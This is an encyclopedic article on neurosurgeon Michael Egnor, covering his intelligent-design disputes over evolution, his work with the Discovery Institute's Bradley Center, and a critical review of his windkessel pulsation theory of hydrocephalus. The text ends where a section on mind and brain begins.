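# Michael Egnor: neurosurgeon, hydrocephalus researcher and Discovery Institute writer on mind and AI

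## Surgical career and the turn to intelligent design

Michael Egnor is an American pediatric neurosurgeon and a professor at Stony Brook University on Long Island, New York. He also writes and speaks for the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that is the main promoter of intelligent design. Intelligent design is the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. The scientific community rejects it as a form of creationism.

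Four of Egnor's positions have been disputed. He thinks hydrocephalus, an enlargement of the brain's fluid-filled chambers, is a disorder of the pulse that each heartbeat sends into the skull. He also holds that living things show design, that the human mind is partly immaterial, and that machines cannot think. He has published his hydrocephalus research in medical journals, and he argues for the other three positions mostly on the Discovery Institute's websites, in talks and podcasts, and in *The Immortal Mind*, a 2025 book he wrote with Denyse O'Leary.

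### Training and practice

Egnor earned his medical degree at Columbia University's College of Physicians and Surgeons, interned at Mount Sinai in New York, and trained in neurological surgery at Jackson Memorial Hospital, according to Stony Brook University's *Michael Egnor, MD*. Jackson Memorial is the University of Miami's teaching hospital. Egnor joined the Stony Brook faculty in 1991 and directs the neurosurgery residency. He has also served as director of pediatric neurosurgery and vice-chairman of neurosurgery, according to his publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Michael Egnor*.

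His patients include children with hydrocephalus, brain tumors, spina bifida and severe head injuries. He also treats Chiari malformations, in which the lowest part of the brain sits too low in the opening at the base of the skull, and craniosynostosis, in which the plates of a baby's skull fuse too early. He is on the scientific advisory board of the Hydrocephalus Association, an American patient and research organisation.

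Two of his operations made the news. In 2005 he operated on a two-year-old boy after the father's SUV crushed the child's head. New York magazine covered the case that June and named Egnor one of the city's best doctors the same year. Newsday told the story in 2007. In 2016 he operated on a baby born with a deformed head, and Newsday and CBS News reported that December on how Stony Brook had rebuilt the skull. A British tabloid's headline credited "a 3D-printed skull", but Newsday reported that the printer had made a model that helped with the rebuilding.

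Egnor's supporters often cite the number of brain operations he has done. In 2007 he put it at over 4,000 in 20 years. Mind Matters (2025), a Discovery Institute site, put it at over 7,000. The two figures are consistent, at something under 200 operations a year, but each comes from either Egnor or his publisher.

### Conversion and the first doubts about Darwin

As a student, Egnor was, in his words, "an enthusiastic materialist" who believed the mind was wholly physical. He said on a Mind Matters (2025) podcast that he had converted to Christianity about 25 years earlier (around 2000), partly because of what he had seen of the mind and the brain.

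The rest of the reason is a story Egnor has often told, including in *The Immortal Mind*, on the Christian doctors' podcast CMDA Matters, and in *From Operating Room to Chapel*, from the Institute's Mind Matters. The fullest version opens his book and is reprinted in The Daily Declaration's *Miracles and Neuroscience* (2026). Egnor feared that his infant son was autistic and would never know him. One night, after seeing a patient at a Catholic hospital, he went into the chapel and prayed to a God he did not believe in. He heard a voice in his head reply that he was doing the same thing to God. The next morning he asked a local church to baptize him. Within days the child was smiling and looking people in the eye, which Egnor took for a miracle. But a specialist had told the parents that it was too soon to be sure of anything, so the change in the boy is weak evidence of a miracle.

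In *One Doctor's Journey to Becoming a Darwin Doubter* (2007), an episode of the Discovery Institute podcast ID The Future, Egnor said he had early private doubts that Darwinian processes could produce new biological information. Reading William Dembski and Michael Behe, two leading theorists of intelligent design, led him to express those doubts openly. Two years later, in a Forbes essay, he gave Michael Denton's *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985) the main credit for his turn against Darwinism, as the blog Science and Creation (2009) noted.

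Denton, a biochemist, based one of that book's best-known arguments on cytochrome c, a protein that animals, plants, fungi and many bacteria carry in slightly different versions. A bacterium's version differs from those of yeast, wheat, tuna and horse by nearly equal amounts. Denton expected a fish to be closer to a bacterium than a horse is, so he took this result as evidence of separate types with nothing in between. Biologists reply that branching descent predicts this pattern. Fish and horses share an ancestor whose line had long since split from the bacteria, so both have had the same time to diverge from them. Denton dropped some of the book's claims in a later one.

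Critics suspect that Egnor's religion led him to his views on biology. The dates are consistent with this, since he converted about seven years before he began publicly attacking Darwinism. But whatever his motive, the strength of his arguments about proteins or fossils depends on the evidence.

### The 2007 essay on doctors and evolution

Egnor became a public figure in this dispute in February 2007, when the Discovery Institute issued a press release quoting him as calling Darwinism "a trivial idea". He had signed the institute's list of scientists who dissent from Darwinism. The release also emphasized his awards, as Freethought Blogs (2007) noted while mocking it. Mike Lemonick, a journalist blogging for Time, objected that Egnor was no expert on evolution, and Egnor argued back in the comment threads.

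Egnor's central challenge, in a comment on the biologist PZ Myers's blog, was to ask how much new "specified information" random variation and natural selection can generate. He wanted a measured rate, with a reference, and he ruled out in advance a list of papers on gene duplication. Evolution of the Hoax's *Michael Egnor On Evolution* (2012) preserves the comment.

Specified information is Dembski's term for, roughly, a pattern that is very improbable and also matches some independent description. Biologists have no agreed way to measure it in a genome, so nobody could have given Egnor the number he asked for. They can describe one way new functions arise, in which a copying error duplicates a gene, one copy keeps the old function, and mutations sometimes give the other copy a new one. Egnor was right that a stack of papers is not a measurement, but the lack of an agreed measure is at least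 as much a problem for people whose argument depends on specified information.

In March 2007 Egnor turned to a subject he knew better, whether doctors need to study evolution. Alliance for Science, a non-profit group, had invited high school students to answer "Why would I want my doctor to have studied evolution?" Egnor published his own answer on 9 March on Evolution News, the Institute's site on evolution and design (now Science and Culture Today). By 12 March Reasonable Kansans had welcomed him as a regular writer there in *Dr. Egnor joins Evolution News & Views* (2007). The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, congratulated the student winners that May.

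He found the question odd. Respectful Insolence's *Train wreck, thy name is Egnor* (2007) quotes him as writing that nobody would sponsor a contest on why doctors should study anatomy, because everybody knows that anatomy matters to medicine. He then listed the people who treat a brain tumor. The list, reproduced in Debunking Christianity (2008), runs from the physicist who designed the scanner to the pathologist and the nurses, and includes no evolutionary biologist. He added that medical schools have no courses in evolution and no departments of it, and that Edward Jenner had a vaccine before Darwin was born. He also claimed that no Nobel prize in medicine had gone to work in evolutionary biology and that the theory's only contribution to medicine was eugenics.

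In the essay, Egnor said that he uses sciences that deal with change in organisms, namely genetics, population biology and microbiology. He claimed that evolutionary biology, "as distinct from these scientific fields", "contributes nothing to modern medicine".

He also claimed that doctors were on his side, writing that nearly two-thirds of them do not believe that humans arose merely by chance and natural selection. According to The Panda's Thumb's *Egnoring the Data* (2007), he misused a survey. One of the survey's three answers suited people who think that God guided evolution. Egnor counted all the doctors who chose it as doubters, although many religious people accept evolution and reject intelligent design. The post's title put the share of doctors on the side of evolution at 78%.

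### Humburg's reply

The longest reply to the essay was *Egnorance* (2007), which Burt Humburg, a physician then at Penn State, wrote for The Panda's Thumb. He coined the word to mean a mixture of ignorance and arrogance, and critics still use it.

Besides the insults, there is a serious argument about what it means for medicine to need a science. A doctor can give aspirin after a heart attack because the guidelines call for it, without ever learning that aspirin disables an enzyme platelets use to form clots. That doctor may be very good, but the guideline still rests on the biochemistry. Humburg viewed evolution the same way. A surgeon may never think about it on a ward round, but the people who work out what surgeons should do may still need it.

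Humburg was also effective on the curriculum. Medical schools don't teach calculus or introductory chemistry either, because they expect students to have learned them already, and the American entrance exam tests evolution. Humburg's own licensing exam had included a question on the Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, the basic equation of population genetics. He also found several professors of evolution in the anatomy department of Egnor's own university, where the doctoral programme offered "an evolutionary perspective in the analysis of morphology".

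Other parts of the reply are weaker. Humburg counted every animal experiment as a use of evolution because he thought only common ancestry justifies applying results from rats to people. Common ancestry does explain why rats are informative, but physicians were learning from animals many centuries before Darwin, and a believer in design can accept that rats and people are alike without accepting common ancestry as the reason. His Nobel examples have the same problem. The discoverers of insulin worked with dogs, and Hodgkin and Huxley with squid nerves, but neither prize was for work on evolution. On that point, Egnor's sentence was roughly right until 2022, when Svante Pääbo won the medicine prize for discoveries about extinct human relatives and human evolution.

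Advocates of evolution in medicine concede more of Egnor's description than Humburg did, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. *Darwin in medical school*, a Stanford Medicine article, treats the subject's absence from the curriculum as a problem, and *Nothing in medicine makes sense, except in the light of evolution* describes its "near complete absence" from medical school. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, told Stanford's magazine that doctors who don't learn it end up with false beliefs about disease.

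### Antibiotic resistance as a test case

Antibiotic resistance is the usual counter-example to Egnor's claim, and it is a fair one to raise with a surgeon who treats hydrocephalus. The standard treatment is a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain, and Stony Brook Medicine's *Hydrocephalus (Water on the Brain)* warns patients that infection is a common complication of shunts.

Antibiotic resistance spreads by natural selection, fast enough for hospital staff to observe. A large population of bacteria usually contains a few cells that can survive a given drug because of a chance mutation or a gene picked up from other bacteria. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply and pass the trait on.

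Doctors can also use the theory to counter drug resistance. Suppose one cell in ten million resists drug A, one in ten million resists drug B, and the two mutations arise independently. An infection of a billion cells will then contain about a hundred that resist A, and a doctor who gives A alone leaves those hundred to multiply without competition. Only one cell in a hundred trillion resists both drugs, so the chance that this infection contains one is about 1 in 100,000. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this kind of reason.

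Egnor's essay already contains a reply of sorts. He wrote that scientists discovered antibiotics without help from evolutionary theory, and he assigned the study of changing microbes to microbiology and population biology, which he accepts. A line from his much later article against Myers survives in a copy of his Institute author page, *Michael Egnor*. In it, he referred to "whatever little contribution" Darwinism makes to understanding bacteria, then denied that we can learn anything about man from it.

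Some doctors have defended a narrower version of the claim. In ASA's *Medicine and Evolution*, a 2008 exchange on a mailing list for Christians in science, a practising physician argued that Egnor had meant only the encounter between doctor and patient, and had left research on resistance to others. Another member answered that a surgeon needs to understand evolution if he doesn't want his patients to die of an infection. David Gorski, a surgeon and a critic of Egnor's side, took a position between the two in Pacific Standard's *Why Do Some Doctors Reject Evolution?*. He said "you probably don't need to understand evolution" to do an operation, but he would not want an infectious-disease specialist who rejected it. Why Evolution Is True's *Harriet Hall on Darwinian medicine* (2012) quotes Hall, a physician with doubts about "Darwinian medicine" as a separate discipline. Even she named drug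 resistance as the best-known case of evolutionary thinking that doctors already use.

The dispute depends on whether natural selection among bacteria belongs to evolutionary biology or only to microbiology. If it belongs only to microbiology, Egnor's claim holds, but only because he has assigned the useful part of evolutionary theory to another field. Humburg objected that the fields can't be separated this way, because biologists combined genetics with natural selection in the first half of the twentieth century, and population biology has included evolution ever since. He seems right. Egnor could still make the more modest claim that a neurosurgeon can operate well without a view on the ancestry of whales, which Gorski, for one, would grant.

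### *Expelled*

The reaction to the essay led to Egnor's appearance in *Expelled: No Intelligence Allowed* (2008), a documentary in which the actor and writer Ben Stein argues that universities persecute supporters of intelligent design. Stein says in the film that "Darwinists were quick to try and exterminate this new threat", and Egnor says that the "viciousness" and "baseness" of the response shocked him. The National Center for Science Education, which set up a website to rebut the film, replied that Egnor must never have been on the internet before.

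The joke is a little unfair, because the bloggers' posts about Egnor were abusive. Still, his case is weak evidence for the film's thesis, since he remains a professor at Stony Brook and runs its neurosurgery training programme.

### The Forbes essay and Jerry Coyne

In February 2009, a week before the 200th anniversary of Darwin's birth, Forbes published Egnor's "A Neurosurgeon, Not A Darwinist" in an online issue about Darwin. This time he attacked the theory itself, writing that the claims of evolutionary biologists "go wildly beyond the evidence". He argued that the fossil record lacks transitional forms and that the chemistry of the cell makes no sense without an intelligent designer.

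Steven Novella, a neurologist who has argued with Egnor for years, replied within a day in NeuroLogica Blog's *Egnor in Forbes on Evolution* (2009), complaining that Egnor had phrased some of his misleading statements as questions. The better-known reply came from Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist who had just published a book on the evidence for evolution. Forbes ran it on 12 February, and Coyne explained why he wrote it the same day on his own site, Why Evolution Is True, in *In which I am forced to take on Forbes magazine* (2009). He argued that Egnor's points were old and wrong, and that Forbes should not have printed them for balance, since a medical degree does not make anyone an authority on evolution.

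Coyne relied on evidence rather than authority, linking to support for common ancestry, transitional forms, vestigial organs and new biochemical systems that arose by natural selection, as he recalled in Why Evolution Is True's *Forbes loses it again over evolution* (2009). He called Egnor "decades out of date" and pointed out that Denton had since taken back claims Egnor still relied on.

Egnor's position on fossils is untenable. One of the transitional forms he said did not exist is *Ambulocetus natans*, an early whale with working legs. Its discoverer, Hans Thewissen, taught anatomy at a medical school in Ohio, and Humburg had already cited him in 2007 as an example of the professors that Egnor said medical schools did not have. The argument from the cell is harder to refute with a single specimen because it relies on what nobody has yet explained. This is also its weakness, since a gap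 in the explanation of some cellular machine shows that biologists have work left to do, and inferring a designer from that gap takes a further argument.

Egnor answered Coyne with a series of articles on the Institute's site. In the same month he also argued against Novella that molecular genetics had refuted the tree of life, a claim that NeuroLogica Blog's *Egnor Sinks to New Lows* (2009) addresses. The claim has some basis. Bacteria pass genes to their neighbours as well as to their offspring, so the deepest branches of the tree are tangled, and biologists disagree about how to draw them. But this does not affect the branches that creationists care about most. Gene comparisons still place humans beside chimpanzees, and both among the other apes.

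Coyne and Egnor have argued publicly for years. In 2018 Egnor attacked a post about a course that takes students to Darwin's house, and Coyne responded on Why Evolution Is True with *Creationist Michael Egnor on an especially loony anti-Darwin rant* (2018). By 2026 they were arguing about free will. At an Institute conference in Dallas, Egnor mocked Coyne and two other writers who deny free will. Coyne went through the talk point by point in *ID advocate Michael Egnor defends free will, misleads his audience* (2026) and concluded that Egnor's religion had led him to reject materialism.

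### The Bradley Center and Mind Matters

That change of subject came after the Discovery Institute announced a new centre on minds and machines in June 2018, in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018). The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence is named after an engineer who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which the Institute credits with helping to start a revolution in scientific thinking. Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University who works on neural networks, directs the centre, and Mind Matters is its website.

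The Walter Bradley Center openly describes its mission, in *About the Center*, as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and it wants to help people realise that they are not machines. This is relevant to readers of Mind Matters because its publisher had already decided whether a machine could think before the first article appeared.

Egnor spoke at the official launch of the Walter Bradley Center in Seattle on 11 July 2018. He argued that computers cannot think, and expanded the talk into an article for the site, *Neurosurgeon Outlines Why Machines Can't Think* (2018). A biography printed with his *Moral Law Demonstrates God's Existence* gives his title as Senior Fellow at the center.

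He also argues his case before less sympathetic audiences. Early in 2026 he spoke at Cornell University at the invitation of the local chapter of Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open debate on campuses. In *An Evening With Michael Egnor at Cornell* (2026), Tom Winkler, an admirer who travelled from Texas to hear him, put the audience at 35 to 40 people, many of them open materialists. Egnor asked them for evidence against his claims about the mind and the brain, and offered his cell phone number to anyone who found some later.

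## His theory of hydrocephalus and the theory it opposes

Egnor published his first model of the pulse inside the skull in 2001, six years before his essays on evolution, and has worked on the subject since. He wants to replace an account of hydrocephalus that doctors have held for about a century.

### The standard account

The standard account treats hydrocephalus as a problem with the circulation of cerebrospinal fluid (CSF). Most CSF is secreted by the choroid plexuses, tufts of tissue in the brain's four ventricles. It flows from the two lateral ventricles into the third, then through a narrow channel called the cerebral aqueduct into the fourth, and out into the subarachnoid space, the layer of fluid around the brain and spinal cord. From there it drains into the blood and lymph. An adult makes roughly half a litre a day. According to Hladky and Barrand's *Regulation of brain fluid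 volumes and pressures* (2024), the skull holds about 250 millilitres at any one time, of which about 33 are in the ventricles.

The choroid plexuses keep secreting CSF at nearly the same rate when the pressure rises, so fluid collects behind any blockage. After infancy the skull cannot stretch, so brain, blood and CSF share a fixed volume, and one can grow only if another shrinks (the Monro-Kellie doctrine). The ventricles therefore take space from the brain as they enlarge, and the pressure usually rises. In a baby the skull can expand, so the head grows.

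Non-communicating (or obstructive) hydrocephalus involves a blockage inside the ventricles or at their exits. In communicating hydrocephalus, CSF leaves the ventricles freely, and the problem lies further along its path. The traditional explanation is poor absorption at the arachnoid villi, small structures through which CSF passes into the large veins.

The best evidence for this account is that a visible block enlarges the ventricles upstream of it. *Integrated understanding of hydrocephalus* (Thomale, 2021) describes how a block at the outlet of one lateral ventricle enlarges only that ventricle. A closed aqueduct enlarges the three ventricles before it, and closed exits from the fourth ventricle enlarge all four. One would expect this pattern if fluid backs up, and surgeons can often treat patients with these blocks by opening a new passage for the fluid.

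Communicating hydrocephalus is harder to explain. Older people can develop normal pressure hydrocephalus, in which the ventricles are enlarged without high pressure and the patient has trouble with walking, memory and bladder control. In another disorder, pseudotumor cerebri, the pressure is high and CSF meets more resistance on its way into the blood, but the ventricles stay their normal size. If poor absorption enlarges ventricles, it should enlarge them in pseudotumor cerebri too.

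Hladky and Barrand answer that the obstructions are in different places. When CSF cannot leave the subarachnoid space, the pressure rises without much change in volume. Communicating hydrocephalus needs an obstruction earlier on the route, between the base of the brain and the sites of outflow. For normal pressure hydrocephalus, they suggest a subtle obstruction with lower fluid pressure somewhere beyond it. This seems a reasonable repair to the theory, although they say that the development of hydrocephalus needs further study.

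Doctors can measure absorption by infusing fluid into the lower back and watching how far the pressure rises. Poca (2026), in *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, recalculated the results of published meta-analyses and found that none of the usual cut-offs for resistance to outflow predicts well enough to determine who will benefit from a shunt. Poca blames this partly on inconsistent test methods and partly on the lack of an agreed way to confirm the diagnosis. Because of these problems, the result doesn't refute the standard theory, but if absorption is as central as that theory holds, the test should predict better than it does.

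### The heartbeat in a closed skull

Egnor starts from the fact that nearly all CSF movement is back and forth. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skull and CSF out into the spinal canal, and then the CSF returns. This is undisputed, and Hladky and Barrand also describe the net flow as a small drift on top of much larger oscillations.

"Windkessel" is German for an air chamber, the part of an old fire engine that turned the pump's strokes into a steady jet. Elastic arteries do the same job in most of the body. They stretch with each beat and recoil between beats, so blood reaches the capillaries in a smooth stream. The skull is rigid, so an artery inside it can stretch only by displacing something else. In Egnor's account, the expanding arteries displace CSF and brain tissue, which squeeze the veins. The pulse passes from arteries to veins through the CSF and bypasses the capillaries, which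 it could damage.

He argues that hydrocephalus occurs when this system fails. If disease obstructs the pulse's route through the subarachnoid space, more of the pulse goes into the ventricles and the capillaries. The ventricles adapt by enlarging, which gives the pulse an easier path. A shunt works because it drains pulsatile energy.

Other researchers have had similar ideas, and Egnor differs from them mainly in how much he tries to explain by the pulse. Wagshul, Eide and Madsen (2011), in *The pulsating brain*, discuss how the skull accommodates the pulse without elastic surroundings, but they also report a measurable pulse in the brain's smallest vessels, where Egnor's group thinks a healthy brain has almost none. The conference report *Hydrocephalus 2008, 17–20th September, Hannover Germany* summarises a talk in which Michael Kiefer said the disease starts with a hindered windkessel.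 The radiologist Dan Greitz had earlier proposed a related theory, which *The Role of the Craniocervical Junction in Craniospinal Hydrodynamics and Neurodegenerative Conditions* reviews.

His group often points out that the net flow is small. *Ventriculomegaly without elevated intracranial pressure?* (Mani, Basem and colleagues, 2025), on which Egnor is the last author, puts the peak kinetic energy of the pulse where the brain meets the spinal cord at 100,000 times that of the net flow in the aqueduct. But this difference in energy has no bearing on whether CSF accumulates, and a small flow can still fill a space. If the body absorbed 1% less CSF than it made and nothing compensated, the surplus would be about 5 millilitres a day, enough to double the volume of the ventricles in a week.

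### The papers from 2001 to 2026

*A model of intracranial pulsations* (2001) treated the contents of the skull as an oscillator, like a weight on a spring, and proposed that in health its natural frequency matches the heart rate. Since the same equations govern an electrical circuit, Egnor and his co-authors could simulate the skull with one. In *A model of pulsations in communicating hydrocephalus* (2002), which later papers have cited about 150 times, they applied the method to disease by raising the opposition to the pulse in the subarachnoid space. The circuit then reproduced large ventricles, pressure waves, reduced blood flow and poor absorption of CSF. Egnor could therefore accept that many patients absorb CSF badly and still deny that this made them ill.

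*The cerebral Windkessel and its relevance to hydrocephalus*, a 2006 conference abstract by Egnor, the imaging researcher Mark Wagshul and Madsen, describes the windkessel as a filter that removes one frequency. Two animal studies by Egnor and Wagshul followed in 2009, one on rats and one on the pulse in healthy dogs.

In 2019 Egnor published "The cerebral windkessel as a dynamic pulsation absorber" in BIO-Complexity, a journal linked to intelligent design. A dynamic absorber is a device such as the heavy weight near the top of a skyscraper that swings against the building's sway, and Egnor thinks the moving brain opposes the arterial pulse in the same way. The group published the circuit again in a mainstream journal, the Journal of Neurosurgery: Pediatrics, so the argument doesn't depend on its publication in BIO-Complexity, which is an odd choice for a paper on brain physiology and may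 leave readers wondering how rigorously the paper was reviewed.

The first paper there, *Why don't ventricles dilate in pseudotumor cerebri?* (2022), argues that high pressure in the veins disturbs the steady flow of blood but leaves the CSF spaces open. The pulse gets through as usual, so the ventricles have nothing to adapt to. This is probably the theory's most attractive result, since it explains a standing puzzle with the same circuit. But Hladky and Barrand's account of where the obstruction lies also explains it, so pseudotumor doesn't favour either side.

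*A quantitative model of the cerebral windkessel* (2023) compared the circuit with the dog recordings and sorted the disorders by what has gone wrong in the path of the pulse. Obstructive hydrocephalus has too much resistance, and normal pressure hydrocephalus has too little inertia and tissue that is too soft. In the latest paper, *A model of hydrocephalus due to windkessel impairment* (May 2026), Egnor and his colleagues fed arterial pressure from the 12 dogs into a simpler circuit and imitated an obstructed subarachnoid space with flow values from published MRI studies of patients. The circuit produced the main features of hydrocephalus without any failure of absorption. This makes the pulsation theory a possible explanation, but it can't show that absorption is normal in patients, because the model leaves absorption out.

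### Animal experiments

The most direct support for a pulsation theory is an experiment that Concezio Di Rocco and colleagues published in 1978. They put a balloon into a ventricle and made it pulse in time with the heart. The ventricles enlarged, although the average pressure stayed the same and nothing blocked the flow. Thomale, a pediatric neurosurgeon in Berlin, treats the experiment as the origin of the pulsation theories. It shows that a strong enough artificial pulse can enlarge a ventricle, but it does not establish that the body ever produces one that strong.

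Mani and colleagues also cite experiments in which removing the choroid plexus on one side, and cutting off the artery that feeds it, kept the ventricle on that side from enlarging. They take this as evidence about the pulse, because the choroid plexus pulsates. But the choroid plexus also makes the fluid, so the standard theory predicts the same result. Their better example is that infusing saline into the ventricles, which imitates an excess of fluid, did not enlarge them.

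Wagshul, McAllister and colleagues (2009) injected kaolin, a clay that scars tissue, at the base of the brain in 18 rats (*Ventricular dilation and elevated aqueductal pulsations in a new experimental model*). Half developed large ventricles, which on average held about eight times the normal volume, and their pulse of CSF through the aqueduct was about 160 times normal. Enlargement was worst in rats whose pulse stayed very high and mild in those with a mild rise that faded within a week.

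That is a real association, but the individual animals varied a great deal, and Egnor and his coauthors called the relationship complex. Kaolin obstructs the net flow of CSF as well as the pulse. Both the pulse and the ventricles had changed by the first day after the injection, so the experiment could not show which changed first.

### The circuit and the dogs

In the group's circuit, voltage represents pressure, current represents flow, and charge represents volume. A capacitor stores charge as an elastic vessel stores fluid. An inductor opposes changes in current as a fluid's inertia opposes changes in speed, and a resistor represents friction. Direct current (DC) represents steady blood flow, and alternating current (AC) represents the pulse.

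The important part is a tank circuit, which is a capacitor and an inductor connected in parallel. At one frequency, current oscillates between them and very little alternating current gets past, while direct current passes through the inductor. A tank circuit tuned to the heart rate and placed in front of the capillaries gives them the steady flow without the pulse.

To see whether a real skull behaves this way, the researchers anaesthetised 12 healthy dogs. They put one pressure sensor in the carotid artery and a second sensor one to two centimetres into the brain, and recorded for about 15 minutes. They then fitted a statistical model with arterial pressure as the input and brain pressure as the output. The circuit's suppression of the pulse matched the dogs' to within 2.5%.

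The fit is good evidence that a tank circuit can describe how a healthy dog's skull damps the pulse. None of the dogs had hydrocephalus, so it does not test Egnor's claims about the disease.

### A worked example

The group calculates the windkessel's effectiveness as *W* = *IE*/*R*, where *I* is inertance (the fluid version of inertia), *E* is elastance (stiffness), and *R* is the resistance that the pulse meets in the CSF path. The formula has the same form as the standard expression for how strongly a tuned tank circuit opposes alternating current, which is why a high *W* means well-protected capillaries.

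Mani and colleagues used it to simulate normal pressure hydrocephalus. Old age hardens the arteries, which in their view lowers *I*, and softens the brain, which lowers *E*. They halved both. Then they halved *R* to represent enlarged ventricles, and halved it again to represent a shunt. With their starting values, the formula gives these results:

| Stage | *I* | *E* | *R* | *W* | Share of normal |
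|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 127.0 | 3,333 | 225.1 | 1,880 | 100% |
| Stiff arteries, soft brain | 63.5 | 1,667 | 225.1 | 470 | 25% |
| Ventricles enlarge | 63.5 | 1,667 | 112.6 | 940 | 50% |
| Surgeon adds a shunt | 63.5 | 1,667 | 56.3 | 1,880 | 100% |

In the simulation, the power of the capillary pulse rose at the second stage, fell partway at the third and returned to normal at the fourth.

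This requires only a small enlargement. For *R* the authors use Poiseuille's law, in which the resistance of a tube varies as 1/*r*⁴, where *r* is its radius. Widening a channel by about 19% therefore halves its resistance, and widening it by about 41% reduces the resistance to a quarter.

### Problems with the model

The recovery in the table follows arithmetically from the numbers the authors chose. They halved *I* and *E* to change *W* four-fold, because an earlier researcher, Eldon Foltz, had found up to four times the normal pulse power in the ventricles of patients with chronic hydrocephalus. This divided *W* by four. They then divided *R* by four, which returned *W* to its original value. Any other pair of matching numbers would have produced the same recovery.

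In the simulation, the shunt restores *W* only because the ventricles stay enlarged and contribute half of the fall in resistance. Yet the paper says that a shunt removes the need for large ventricles. If the ventricles shrank back, *W* would drop to 50% again, unless the shunt alone could lower resistance as much as the two do together.

The theory needs values for the inertance, elastance and resistance involved in the tiny movements of capillary walls. The paper concedes that nobody has measured these in the skull, so the authors chose values in line with studies of the aorta, the body's largest artery.

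The paper's treatment of inertance is weaker still. The paper equates inertance with the size of the pulse, so stiff arteries, which move less, lower *I*. In ordinary fluid mechanics, inertance depends on the fluid's density and the channel's shape, not on how hard the heart pushes. It also falls as the channel widens, in proportion to 1/*r*². If enlarging the ventricles lowers both *R* and *I*, then *W* grows only as *r*², and the channel would have to double in width to have the same effect as a 41% widening in the simple version.

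The model also leaves out changes in the veins and the glymphatic system, a proposed network that washes waste from the brain along the outside of blood vessels, though studies have found both disturbed in normal pressure hydrocephalus. Mani and colleagues suggest that high venous pressure may be an adaptation that stiffens the softened brain, or a result of the failing windkessel. Because the theory can treat high venous pressure as either a remedy or damage, it is hard to test with that finding.

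The most pointed criticism of Egnor's theory came from Wilkie, Drapaca and Sivaloganathan (2012), in *A Mathematical Investigation of the Role of Intracranial Pressure Pulsations*. They observe that everyone's brain pulsates, at a rate that changes with the heart rate, and ask, "why don't we all have this condition?" The changing rate is a problem for a theory based on tuning, because if your heart rate doubles when you run, the ratio of *E* to *I* must rise about four-fold to keep the circuit in tune. Heavy damping would ease the problem somewhat by letting the circuit suppress a wider band of frequencies.

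Wilkie and colleagues then modelled the brain as a fluid-filled sponge and as a solid that gives slowly under load. In both models, the pulse of a healthy brain was too weak to damage the tissue around the ventricles, so they concluded that pulsations cannot be the primary cause of hydrocephalus. They also found that in infants, a small pressure difference across the brain could enlarge the ventricles if it lasted long enough.

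Egnor has a partial defence, since his recent papers describe enlargement as an adaptation, which does not require the pulse to tear anything. His group has not been consistent about this. Its meeting abstract in *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* (2023) attributes the enlargement to increased pulse pressure against the white matter around the ventricles, which is much closer to what Wilkie and colleagues tested. If enlargement is an active response, some force or process must still move the ventricle's walls, and Mani and colleagues do not say what it is.

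A strong pressure pulse could also be a result of hydrocephalus rather than its cause. Wagshul, Eide and Madsen explain that the skull's contents become stiffer as pressure rises, so the same spurt of blood produces a bigger pressure pulse. A patient whose pressure is high for some other reason should therefore also have a strong pulse. Hladky and Barrand likewise think that raised pulsatility may be a consequence of hydrocephalus. This objection is weaker for normal pressure hydrocephalus than for the other forms, because the average pressure is not raised.

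Thomale proposes seven factors instead of a single cause: pulsatility, production, absorption, venous outflow, breathing, and the major and minor routes of flow. He expects their importance to differ from patient to patient. On present evidence, this view is easier to defend than either theory alone.

### The 2026 editorial

Neurosurgical researchers who had no part in the May 2026 study, "Hydrocephalus, pulsatility and the windkessel effect", wrote an editorial on it in the same journal. They concluded that "It is time for neurosurgeons to abandon the bulk-flow model of CSF physiology", as quoted in MedBound Times' *The Cause of Hydrocephalus Reconsidered*, and called the paper an important step in the right direction.

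The editorial is more measured in its praise for the model. It says the circuit "corresponds nicely to the physical conditions that the authors have chosen", which leaves open whether they chose the right ones. The university's announcement, Stony Brook Medicine's *New Research Reconsiders the Cause of Hydrocephalus* (2026), mentions that "key questions" remain but doesn't list them.

In the same announcement Egnor says, "We showed that the conventional understanding of the cause of hydrocephalus is not correct." The paper only proposes this. He was more careful that September in a page for patients on Stony Brook Medicine's health site, where he wrote that the traditional view "still explains many cases" and that scientists are still testing the new one.

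### What would decide between the theories

Researchers could test Egnor's theory by measuring whether the pulse or absorption changes first. Premature babies who have had a brain haemorrhage are at risk of hydrocephalus, so researchers could scan them repeatedly before their ventricles grow, and track pressure and absorption as far as is safe. The theory predicts that the pulse will weaken in the subarachnoid space and strengthen in the ventricles while absorption is still normal. If absorption fails first, he is wrong about those patients. Researchers could also repeat the rat experiment with scans every hour or two on the first day.

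A trial could be more decisive. Mani and colleagues do not propose one, but they suggest the right device for it. In 1937 the Norwegian surgeon Arne Torkildsen ran a tube from a lateral ventricle to the cisterna magna, a pool of CSF below the back of the brain. Surgeons later dropped the operation in favour of shunts that drain into the abdomen or the heart. Torkildsen's tube takes no fluid out of the CSF system. In a patient with normal pressure hydrocephalus, whose CSF can already reach the cisterna magna, it should not improve absorption, but it would give the pulse an easier way out of the ventricles.

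Surgeons could therefore assign such patients at random to a Torkildsen tube, an ordinary shunt, or an ordinary shunt with its valve closed for the first few months. Examiners who don't know which treatment each patient received would then test their walking. It would be strong evidence against the absorption theory if the Torkildsen patients improved as much as those with a working shunt, and strong evidence against Egnor's if they did no better than those with a closed valve. Hladky and Barrand report a result that hints in his favour: opening a hole in the floor of the third ventricle, which also removes no fluid from the system, sometimes reverses the symptoms. But such a hole could also bypass a hidden obstruction, so the trial would have to exclude patients who have one.

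## His case that the mind is not the brain, and the replies

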